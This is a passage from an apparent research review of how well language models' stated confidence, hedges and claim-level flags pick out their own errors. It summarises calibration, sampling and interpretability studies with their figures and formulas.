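Reading the finished repair seems to have made the estimates worse at telling successes from failures. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. In one case, a copy that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success because the repair needed a setting that would be hard to find. After seeing the repair, another copy estimated 82%, but the repair failed. With 100 tasks, no single difference in AUROC is statistically significant.

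The instruction to look for bugs brought the estimates closer to the real success rates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered the estimates by the same amount on good and bad repairs, so subtracting a fixed number would have had the same effect. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered them more on bad repairs. A similar instruction might improve a split prompt, but these experiments tested estimates for whole tasks, not labels on claims.

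The largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's estimates of its chances averaged 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions. It settled nine (10.3%), and the researchers had all nine proofs checked by computer.

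Part of this gap comes from how the model chose the problems. Its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the problems it rates most highly will include more of the overestimates. But its estimates ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more included four of the nine it settled, while 17 chosen at random would have included fewer than two on average.

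## Flags on separate claims in a long answer

People usually want labels on answers that contain many claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and short texts on science and geography, with about 25 claims per text. In the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were right, so a text of 25 claims would have about seven errors. A single confidence of 72% for the whole text would be well calibrated, but it would not help the reader find the errors.

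Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) note in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* that one score is enough for an answer to "Who is the author of the novel 1984?", but an answer to "Who is George Orwell?" may mix true claims with false ones. Low confidence in one claim is also a poor guide to whether the rest are correct. When Bouchard and colleagues scored whole answers, the score of the least certain claim predicted the share of correct claims much less well than the average score of all the claims did.

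### Cutting an answer into claims

Researchers usually have a language model split a long answer into claims. The sentence "Katherine Ryan was a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer" becomes five claims, one for each profession. Bakman and colleagues ran this step twice, because the first pass often left several claims in one sentence.

The results depend on whether the answer is split into sentences or claims. A sentence is correct only if every claim in it is correct, so only 46% of the sentences in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies counted as correct, compared with 72% of the claims. A flag on a wrong sentence may therefore cover several correct claims, and the reader still has to find the wrong one.

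Cutting an answer into claims seems to cause few errors. Two researchers on Bouchard's team read 410 claims cut from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original, 13 made sense only in context, and three were missing. These were encyclopedic texts, though, and an argument would be harder to cut. If an answer says that Hillary was born in 1919 and was *therefore* 33 on the summit, a list of separate claims keeps the age but loses the inference, so a grader can check the age without checking whether it follows.

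### Checking the claims

A grader, usually a language model in these studies, then compares each claim with a Wikipedia article or search results. To test their grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade equal numbers of claims that Gemini had marked right and wrong. The two models agreed on 89 to 92% of the claims, and on 82 to 85% of the sentences in a similar test. They may also make some of the same mistakes, which these tests would not detect.

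Some claims can't be clearly graded as right or wrong. Bouchard and colleagues dropped subjective claims, such as praise for a person's work. Other claims may be true but missing from the encyclopedia article used to check them. Researchers who count these as wrong overstate the error rate, but if they drop every claim the article doesn't mention, they may also drop fabricated details.

### A hundred claims about twenty people

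Meyer and colleagues, whose trivia results showed high discrimination, also tested stated confidence on separate claims. They had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with up to the first 30,000 characters of each person's Wikipedia article, without seeing the confidence numbers. It labeled 20 claims as contradicted by the article, but the researchers read all 20 and overturned 15 of the labels.

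After this correction, the article supported 83 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle 12. The average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones, and the AUROC across these 88 claims was 0.884. One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of 0.90 or more.

The grader's uncorrected labels could have made these flags appear to miss most errors. Treating any confidence below 0.90 as a flag catches four of the five real errors, a flag recall of 80%. Suppose this threshold also flags a fifth of the correct claims. About three of the 15 correct or undecidable claims that the grader had marked as false would then have a flag. A researcher who trusted the grader would count seven flags on 20 errors and report a flag recall of 35%.

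The researchers reread the claims that the grader had marked as contradicted but not those it had marked as supported, so any error it missed is still among the 83. If all 12 undecided claims were false, the model would have made 17 errors instead of five.

One of the five false claims carried high confidence, so this can happen, but five errors are far too few to show how often. With four of the five flagged, a standard 95% interval for the true flag recall runs from about 38% to 96%. The AUROC is calculated from 5 × 83 = 415 pairs of a false and a true claim, and each false claim appears in a fifth of them. The lower AUROC here than on trivia is therefore no evidence that models judge claims in longer texts less well.

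Most of those 415 pairs also compare claims about different people. Each false claim shares its biography with at most four true ones, so at most 20 pairs compare claims from the same biography. Someone reading a single biography needs to know which of its claims are doubtful, and a good score on pooled claims doesn't guarantee that the flags will show this.

For example, suppose a model writes 20 claims about Mozart, 18 of them right, and gives each a 90% chance of being right. It then writes 20 claims about an obscure composer, 10 of them right, and gives each a 50% chance. Over all 40 claims, the AUROC is 0.74, because the model correctly rated one topic as harder than the other. Among the claims about either composer alone, it is 0.50, no better than chance, so the percentages don't help the reader choose which of those claims to check.

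### Comparing a claim with other answers

Agreement among repeated answers can also be used to score separate claims. If a biography gives a painter's birthplace as Lyon and other versions give Paris and Nantes, the birthplace is doubtful. The simplest version that Bouchard and colleagues tested scores a claim $s$ as

$$c(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_e(y_j,s)$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the new answers, and $p_e(y_j,s)$ is the probability that answer $y_j$ implies the claim. A small model trained to compare texts estimates this probability. A claim that the new answers leave out gets a low score, even if none of them contradicts it. A version that penalized only contradictions ranked the claims less well.

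The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence in each claim. The table gives the AUROC of both methods, with ten extra answers for the sampling score:

| Model | Biographies, stated | Biographies, sampling | Science and geography, stated | Science and geography, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
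| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Sampling ranked the claims better in all ten comparisons, but its lead was smaller on science and geography, where neither method ranked them well. The texts covered the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category, so results may differ for obscure subjects.

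Meyer and colleagues found the opposite on trivia, but they used fewer extra answers and newer models. Stated confidence may have improved enough since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 to change the result for long answers too, but five errors in 20 short biographies are too few to tell.

The better ranking takes more computing. Going from one extra answer to three raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five added less than 0.01 in most cases. With five extra answers and 25 claims, the method needs five more language model calls to write the answers, one to split the original into claims, and 125 comparisons by the small model. Confidence numbers written along with the answer add only a few tokens.

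Bouchard and colleagues dropped the half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies with the lowest sampling scores, and accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. At those rates, 100 claims would contain 28 errors, with about 23 in the dropped half and about five in the half that remains. If dropping a claim counts as flagging it, flag recall is about 82% and flag precision about 46%. A reader who checked the 50 flagged claims would find most of the errors, but would also check about 27 correct claims.

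A user might instead ask the model a new question about each claim. Bouchard and colleagues tested an automated version, in which a model turned each claim into a question and then answered it several times. The AUROC was at most 0.65 on the biographies and 0.59 on the other texts. With one question per claim and six answers per question, 25 claims would need 176 extra calls.

But many single claims don't make good questions. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, so different replies don't indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. Bakman and colleagues found that generating a question for each claim improved their results, but their baseline treated the claim as a complete answer to the original question. Even with these questions, the 19 methods they adapted generally worked less well on long answers than on short ones.

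### Choosing a cutoff

Any numerical score needs a cutoff before it can serve as a flag. Bakman and colleagues chose cutoffs on one set of short questions to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the share each cutoff caught on another set. For stated confidence from Llama 3, a small open model, the share caught differed from the target by 17 percentage points on average, even though both sets came from the same trivia collection. The average gap was 28 points when the cutoff came from mathematics problems. Most other methods had gaps of less than five points within the trivia collection. GPT-4o mini's stated confidence had smaller average gaps than Llama's, at 8 points within the trivia collection and 14 with cutoffs from mathematics problems.

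Bouchard and colleagues report that, for claims in long answers, cutoffs for the sampling score carry over well from one subject to another, but their measure hardly tests this. They use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, apparently for picking out correct claims. For Llama 4 Maverick's texts on science and geography, a cutoff tuned on the same kind of text scored 0.844, and one tuned on biographies scored 0.829. But 73% of the claims in those texts were correct, so accepting every claim would have scored about 0.85.

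### Training a model to score its own sentences

In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. They scored sentences instead of claims to avoid the extra step of splitting the answer into claims. Their main results are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a small model from 2024, and they also tested the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

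The researchers tested the scores in two settings. In free-form tagging, the model writes the answer and the scores together. In iterative tagging, it receives a finished text and scores one sentence at a time, given the earlier sentences and their scores. Free-form tagging is closer to a split prompt, but models are harder to compare because each writes a different text. Iterative tagging avoids this problem by giving every model the same text.

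A fact-checking model with access to evidence gives each sentence a factuality score $f_i$ between 0 and 1, so that a partly correct sentence can fall in between. The training reward depends on how well the stated confidence $c_i$ matches it:

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{f_i\ln c_i+(1-f_i)\ln(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of sentences, while $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ only set the scale. The reward for a sentence is highest when $c_i=f_i$. For a completely false sentence, the logarithmic term is −0.11 at a confidence of 0.1, −0.69 at 0.5 and −2.30 at 0.9, so confident errors reduce the reward the most. The researchers added a small bonus for correct sentences and a penalty for missing or malformed scores. Without the bonus, a model could get the full reward by writing false sentences and scoring them zero.

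They used this reward in a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. They also tried DPO, which trains the model on pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair have the same sentences, but one has the fact-checker's scores and the other has wrong scores chosen at random. The model learns to prefer the text with the fact-checker's scores.

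The table gives Llama 3's rank correlation between confidence and factuality, where 0 means no relation. Training used only the mixed topics, which came from users' conversations with chatbots, so the other two columns test the model on collections it wasn't trained on.

| Method | Mixed topics | Biographies | People, places, films and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked to rate each sentence | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
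| Sampling, no training | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Trained on examples only, finished text | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| GRPO, finished text | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DPO, finished text | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GRPO, own text | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| DPO, own text | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

With prompting alone, the scores barely correlated with the errors. Training raised the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.69, and much of that gain came from imitating examples with accurate scores. Training with the reward improved the ranking further and corrected the size of the scores. On the finished texts about mixed topics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.152 after imitation to 0.025.

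The trained model ranked sentences about as well as the sampling method or better, and it was about 20 times faster because it didn't need to generate extra answers. Averaging its scores with the sampling scores typically raised the correlation by about five more points, which suggests that each set of scores contains information the other lacks.

Another prompted baseline had a much lower calibration error than the sampling method on the mixed topics (0.060 versus 0.215), but its rank correlation was only 0.09.

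GPT-4o graded the sentences for these results. Two people also checked 312 sentences, and GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of their scores, close to the 0.91 between the two people. Grading errors therefore probably explain little of the large gap between prompting and training. As with the biographies, though, a correlation over many texts may partly reflect which topics are hard.

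A user can't get this improvement by changing the prompt, because the method adjusts the model's weights. The weak results for prompting also provide little evidence about the models people use in late 2026. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related training method, in which the model attaches confidence to separate claims while it reasons.

### Tests of the labels themselves

The studies so far measured confidence numbers. No adequate test has compared a model's own "recalled" and "inferred" labels with whether each claim is true. In the closest experiments, either the model didn't choose the labels or the researchers didn't check whether the claims were true.

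Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose attaching a record to each AI answer, with a label such as "stable", "probable" or "speculative". A program assigns the label by applying fixed rules to several scores. For example, an answer is "speculative" if its evidence score is below 0.05. Ozturk and Aydiner propose a test of whether the labels are consistent but have not run it. Even a good result would not show that a language model can label its own claims, because the language model doesn't choose the label.

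They do report trying to measure support for a claim automatically. One score counted how many words a claim shared with its source. On a set of claims constructed for the test, this score averaged 0.890 for claims that the source contradicted and 0.780 for claims that it supported. Word overlap can't separate the two, because a false claim may differ from its source by a single word, as "The bridge opened in 1937" differs from "The bridge opened in 1932".

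The score also ranked contradicted claims against claims the source did not address in the opposite order from the one required. The researchers had required an AUROC of at least 0.65, with the unaddressed claims scoring higher. They got 0.008, which means the contradicted claims scored higher in almost every pair.

A different program looked for conflicts in numbers, dates, names and negations. On constructed claims, it caught 52 of 59 contradictions and wrongly flagged three of 36 other claims. The researchers then tested real answers from their system, using a version of the program that also flagged answers on points the source didn't cover. Excluding 40 borderline answers, it flagged 33 of 59 answers that contained invented material and 46 of 137 clean ones, for a flag recall of 56% and a flag precision of 42%. Flagging the same number of answers at random would have given a recall of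 about 40% and a precision of about 30%, so most of the program's success on constructed claims did not carry over to real answers.

Both researchers belong to the organization that develops the system, which makes their report of these failures more useful. A labeling method that works on simple, prepared contradictions may do little better than chance on the answers people actually receive.

Other experiments measure whether a model expresses uncertainty, but don't check which claims it attaches the uncertainty to. In an informal test of 11 commercial models on 100 scientific questions, an experimenter added seven rules to the prompt, instructing the models to disclose unknowns, grade their evidence and write "I don't have this data" when that was true. The reported rate of disclosing unknowns rose from 4% to 96%, and that of citing sources from 3% to 82%. The weakest model's overall score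 rose from 0.53 to 5.38 out of 10.

A program produced these scores by searching the answers for word patterns. It did not check whether the claims were true, whether the sources supported them or whether the disclosed unknowns were near the errors. An answer could earn credit for admitting a gap in the data and then confidently state a false dosage. The test shows that a prompt can greatly change the form of an answer.

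Models already use a lot of cautious-sounding language. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) compared model and human texts by counting markers of hesitancy that it classes as performed rather than genuine. Their density was 0.114 in the models' texts, 0.057 in texts by human experts and 0.058 in texts by other people. Counting these markers would therefore make a model look more careful than an expert, whether or not its claims were right.

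Researchers already have the methods for a proper test. They could ask a current model to label each claim as recalled or inferred, have a grader check every claim without seeing the labels, and measure how well the labels pick out the errors within each answer. They could also ask the model for a confidence number on each claim to see whether the labels add any information beyond that number.

The test would have to be much larger than the one with 20 biographies. Estimating flag recall to within about ten percentage points requires roughly 100 errors. Finding that many would take about 350 claims, or 14 texts, at Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate on biographies. At the rate Meyer and colleagues found for DeepSeek Flash, it would take about 1,700 claims, and more if errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

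## Whether a model states the uncertainty it holds internally

This kind of test would count the errors that a model's labels miss, but it wouldn't explain why they miss them. There are two possible reasons, and they need different remedies.

Suppose someone asks which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. The model names a different station in each new conversation, but never hedges. The variation is an internal signal of doubt that the model leaves out of its answer. Suppose instead that a model has learned the myth that Einstein failed mathematics and repeats it on every attempt. Its answers don't vary, so a faithful report of its uncertainty would be confident. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call such errors "honest mistakes" in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

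A better prompt or further training might get the model to state its uncertainty about the television claim, or software could compare several of the model's answers and flag the claim. None of these would help with the Einstein myth if the model has no uncertainty to state. Correcting that error takes new information, from better training data, a search tool or a reader who looks the claim up.

A user can get a rough idea of which problem they have by asking the same question in several new conversations. If the answers conflict, the model was uncertain and didn't state it. The user learns less if the answers agree, because the model's activations may encode uncertainty that doesn't change its answers.

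### Measuring faithfulness

Yona and colleagues describe a way to measure faithfulness that Yona developed with other researchers in 2024. To estimate the model's internal confidence in a claim $A$, they ask the same question $k$ more times and count the new answers that contradict it. If there are $m$ of these, the confidence is

$$\mathrm{conf}(A)=1-\frac{m}{k}$$

A second language model then judges how decisive the wording is. It reads the original answer and estimates the probability that a reader would give to the claim from the language alone. If $\mathrm{dec}(A)$ is that probability, the faithfulness of an answer with $n$ claims is

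$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A)-\mathrm{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

For example, suppose a model writes that a painter was born in Lyon, and three of ten further answers name another city, so its internal confidence is 0.7. If the judge rates the unhedged sentence at 1.0, the answer scores 0.7. If the model had written "probably born in Lyon" and the judge had rated that at 0.7, the answer would have scored 1.0. The score doesn't depend on where the painter was actually born.

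A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model whose internal confidence is usually high. Suppose its confidence is 1.0 for 90% of its claims and 0.4 for the rest. If it states every claim without hedging, it averages 0.94 despite flagging none of the doubtful ones. The researchers therefore group claims by internal confidence and give each group equal weight.

On this averaged score, leading models typically get 0.5 to 0.7. Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has nothing to do with its internal confidence. That is correct for a model that sounds certain of everything, but other uninformative models do better. If every claim sounds equally sure, at a level $d$, and internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the score is

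$$1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

| How sure every claim sounds | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.59 |
| 72% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.75 |

A model could thus reach 0.7 by hedging every claim slightly and equally, which wouldn't help readers choose what to check. The range of 0.5 to 0.7 shows that leading models are far from faithful, but showing that their hedges indicate which claims are doubtful would require a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC computed against internal confidence.

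### What a perfectly faithful model could flag

Yona and colleagues argue that models often lack the information to tell their errors from their correct answers. They simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its wrong answers to 5% of all questions by declining when its confidence was low, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

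With the same numbers, out of 100 answers the model would flag 20 of the 25 wrong ones and 39 of the 75 right ones. Flag recall would be 80% and flag precision 34%, compared with 59% and 25% for the same number of flags placed at random. Even though this model reports its uncertainty as well as it can, a reader would have to check 59 answers to find 20 errors.

With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss falls to about 28% of correct answers, and it drops below 5% only with an AUROC of 0.95 or more. In the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed, most AUROCs for realistic factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85. Meyer and colleagues reported higher AUROCs on trivia, but those results involved very few errors, and Yona and colleagues are mainly concerned with rare facts, which are harder.

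Yona and colleagues propose letting the model answer and state its doubts instead of declining. Readers would keep the 39 correct answers, marked as uncertain. They also propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so hedged errors would no longer count as hallucinations. The new definition doesn't save readers any checking, but the proposal to let the model answer with stated doubts is sound, because a doubtful answer is often more useful than none.

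A model could also learn to look faithful without using its internal signal. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question contains a rare name. Such hedges would often match the model's uncertainty, but a reader could predict them from the question alone.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

When a user asks a model how sure it is of an answer, the model might compute a number on the spot from the question and answer. Or it might have already evaluated the answer while processing it and then read out the stored result, much as the source reports described earlier depended on a stored trace. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested both explanations, mainly on trivia questions and the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 model.

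Gemma first answered each question. The researchers then showed it the question and its own answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

The experiments focus on the line break after the answer. A model processes text from left to right, so at that point Gemma hasn't yet reached the request for a confidence level. If information about confidence is already present there, the request didn't prompt it.

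First, the researchers found the direction in Gemma's activations that separates high from low stated confidence, and steered the model by adding or subtracting that direction at one position at a time. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the confidence that Gemma later stated, and the effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma writes its confidence, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

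Next they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, and Gemma's stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break in a single layer recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. In a third experiment, they copied the line-break activations from a question on which Gemma had low confidence into one on which it had high confidence. Its stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer had not changed.

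Finally, they blocked the last token of the prompt from drawing on particular earlier tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. With a shorter prompt, blocking the line break changed about 21%. So Gemma mostly doesn't go back to the question and answer when it states its confidence, although effects of this size don't rule out other routes.

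The stored evaluation contains more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Although the stated confidence drew on more information, the average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75.

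Kumaran and colleagues got similar results with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and with a smaller Qwen model. In Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before answering, information about confidence was also spread across the reasoning, and disrupting only the line break changed nothing.

The Reality Filter requires each label to come before its sentence. The researchers also intervened at the position just before Gemma's answer, and none of those changes affected its stated confidence. A label written there can't use an evaluation that forms only once the answer exists, though it could use earlier signs, such as whether a name is familiar. Nobody has compared labels placed before a claim with labels placed after it. Until someone does, asking for the label after the claim is probably the better choice.

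### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's stated confidence comes from the same information it has about whether it is right. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, most of them not post-trained. They used three prompts, which told the model to solve a problem, to rate its chance of solving it but not solve it, or to give a rating and then solve it.

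They had each model answer every question 50 times to measure its real accuracy. They then trained a probe to predict that accuracy from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Qwen, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions were almost perpendicular.

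That number alone is weak evidence, because a model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Miao and Ungar ran further tests with ten directions for each quantity. Removing all ten accuracy directions left 96 to 99% of the second probe's ability to predict stated confidence. Removing the ten confidence directions left 72 to 96% of the ability to predict accuracy. The two kinds of information seem largely separate in these models.

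Another comparison used one direction for stated confidence and one for accuracy, each calculated as the average difference between activations with high and low values of that quantity. The two directions had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activations associated with higher stated confidence were associated with lower accuracy.

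Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for confidence. But they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem must have caused the reversal by itself. A split prompt also combines the requests for an answer and an assessment, so the result is a reason to try asking for the assessment separately.

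The researchers then used the first probe to correct the stated confidence. For each question, they steered the model until its stated confidence matched the probe's estimate of the model's accuracy. On mathematics problems, this lowered the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

This shows that the models had usable information that their answers didn't include. The steering adds no information, because it makes the model write a number that the probe has already produced, and a developer could show readers that number directly. Some of the information may also be more about the question than the model. A probe that detects hard mathematics problems will predict accuracy fairly well, but an experienced teacher might do the same from the questions alone.

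### Circuits that support the model's own answer

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They tested two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers needed a measure of confidence that they could trace through the model. They used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. With $\ell(c)$ for the logit of the first token of the number $c$, their measure is

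$$L=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{H}}\ell(c)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{L}}\ell(c)$$

The set $\mathcal{H}$ contains six high numbers, from 70 to 99, and the set $\mathcal{L}$ contains six low ones, from 0 to 30. A high $L$ means the model favors high confidence.

For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have answered correctly. They kept the cases in which this change sharply lowered $L$, and traced which connections between the model's components accounted for the difference. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce most of it. Removing the corresponding connections eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high numbers across the two models. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same for all three sets of questions.

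It is odd that a model should become less confident when its wrong answer is replaced with the right one. Zhao and colleagues investigated by trying other replacements. Asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician, Qwen had answered "architect". The table gives the average change in $L$ over many such questions:

| Replacement | In the example | Average change in $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
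| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

All four replacements lowered the model's confidence by about the same amount. The circuit therefore supports the model's own answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.

This conclusion applies to the cases the researchers selected. For some other wrong answers, switching to the truth made the model more confident. A separate analysis traced this to a different circuit, which shared none of its ten most important components with the first. So the model can respond to the truth in some cases, and the circuit for overconfidence is only part of its confidence system.

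Weakening the circuit by replacing the output of ten components with an average reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.570 to 0.018 on one set of questions. A gentler adjustment left a larger calibration error, 0.063, but gave a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161), probably because the stronger intervention had erased some of the differences in confidence between right and wrong answers. Improving calibration alone doesn't require changing the model, since a standard statistical correction of the stated confidence numbers reduced the error to 0.008.

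### Whether the three studies agree

Three findings about a model's stated confidence conflict less than they seem to. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this confidence comes from a real evaluation of the answer. Miao and Ungar find that it is largely separate from accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues find that a large part of it does not depend on whether the answer is true.

The first study traces where the confidence number comes from, but not what the evaluation measures. It could mostly be how settled the model is on its answer, which would fit the replacement experiment, where any answer other than the model's own lowered its confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) supports this reading. For Gemma 3, controlling for stated confidence left 87 to 99% of the above-chance ability to predict whether an answer was right, but only 50 to 79% of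 the ability to predict whether the model would abstain.

The studies also differed in when models rated their confidence and in which answers were examined. Gemma rated answers it had already given. Miao and Ungar's models gave their ratings before solving the problem or without solving it, so those ratings couldn't have drawn on any evaluation that forms after the answer. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose confident errors, which stated confidence had already failed to flag.

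Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 shows that its stated confidence is somewhat related to accuracy, which still conflicts with the other two studies. Gemma is three to nine times as large as the models in those studies, and larger models may connect the two kinds of information better. Running all three sets of experiments on one model would help settle this.

Miao and Ungar conclude that poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Their probe supports the claim of a readout failure for the models they tested. Ruling out a knowledge deficit goes too far as a general claim, because a model that gives the same wrong answer with high certainty every time does have one, and a better readout of its confidence may not reveal it.

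### Whether hedging words keep their meaning

Most models hedge in words, as most people do. Readers might misinterpret a model's "probably", but the word could still be useful if the model used it consistently. Readers could then learn what it means, as they learn that a cautious colleague's "I think so" means yes.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* tested this by measuring how often a model is right when it uses a given phrase. On one set of questions, for example, 20 of the 31 answers that GPT-4o called "fairly certain" were correct, an accuracy of about 65%. The researchers calculated the accuracy of each phrase for seven models on seven sets of questions, then used these figures as confidence scores for new answers.

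The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points for new questions from the same set and 17.7 for questions from other sets. The second figure was slightly worse than the 16.6 for numbers that the models stated themselves, even though the comparison favored the phrases, because the researchers had fitted the phrases' values to actual results and used the models' numbers unadjusted. The phrases' order from safest to riskiest also varied between sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, so a phrase that marked a model's safer answers on one set might mark its riskier ones on another.

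*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* measured faithfulness by comparing each uncertainty phrase a model used with the model's internal confidence, estimated from repeated answers. It tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. The internal confidence associated with a phrase predicted the model's confidence in new answers from the same set with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. For answers from other sets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

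At first sight, most models kept their phrases in a fairly stable order. But the researchers had counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases. The table gives the rank correlation between sets of questions with unhedged sentences included and without them:

| Model | With unhedged sentences | Hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 0.88 | 0.27 |
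| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.46 | 0.18 |

In most of these models, the difference between hedging and not hedging is stable, but readers learn much less from whether the model writes "possibly" or "likely". This is mildly good news for split prompts, which need only two labels, and it suggests that the Reality Filter's choice between [Inference], [Speculation] and [Unverified] may add little. Readers still have to interpret even a two-way distinction for the task at hand, because the internal confidence behind the phrases tended to be higher on easier questions.

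In this test, a prompt that told the models they were good at sensing their own uncertainty made the phrases harder to tell apart by internal confidence for all four models. Earlier work had found that this prompt made hedges, as human readers understand them, match internal confidence better.

### Questions with no right answer

Exam questions without a correct option test whether a model will decline to answer when it should. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct choice from 500 questions in one medical collection and 490 in another. Five leading models chose an answer 55 to 81% of the time on the first collection and 53 to 82% on the second. Prompts that stressed safety lowered these rates but didn't eliminate the errors.

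These rates don't show whether a model failed to detect that the right answer was missing, or whether its activations represented the problem and it chose the nearest option anyway because exam questions are normally answered with a letter.

*Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on medical questions that included the options "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The model chose "None of the above" 73.9% of the time when it was correct, so it often detected that the right answer was missing. But when the question couldn't be answered, it chose "I don't know or cannot answer" only 8.6% of the time.

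Jev, the other model tested, chose "I don't know" on 17 of 162 unanswerable questions. It chose that option wrongly only once. As a flag for unanswerable questions, the option had a precision of 94% and a recall of 10.5%. Jev also gave a substantive medical answer to 52 of 100 questions about an organ that doesn't exist.

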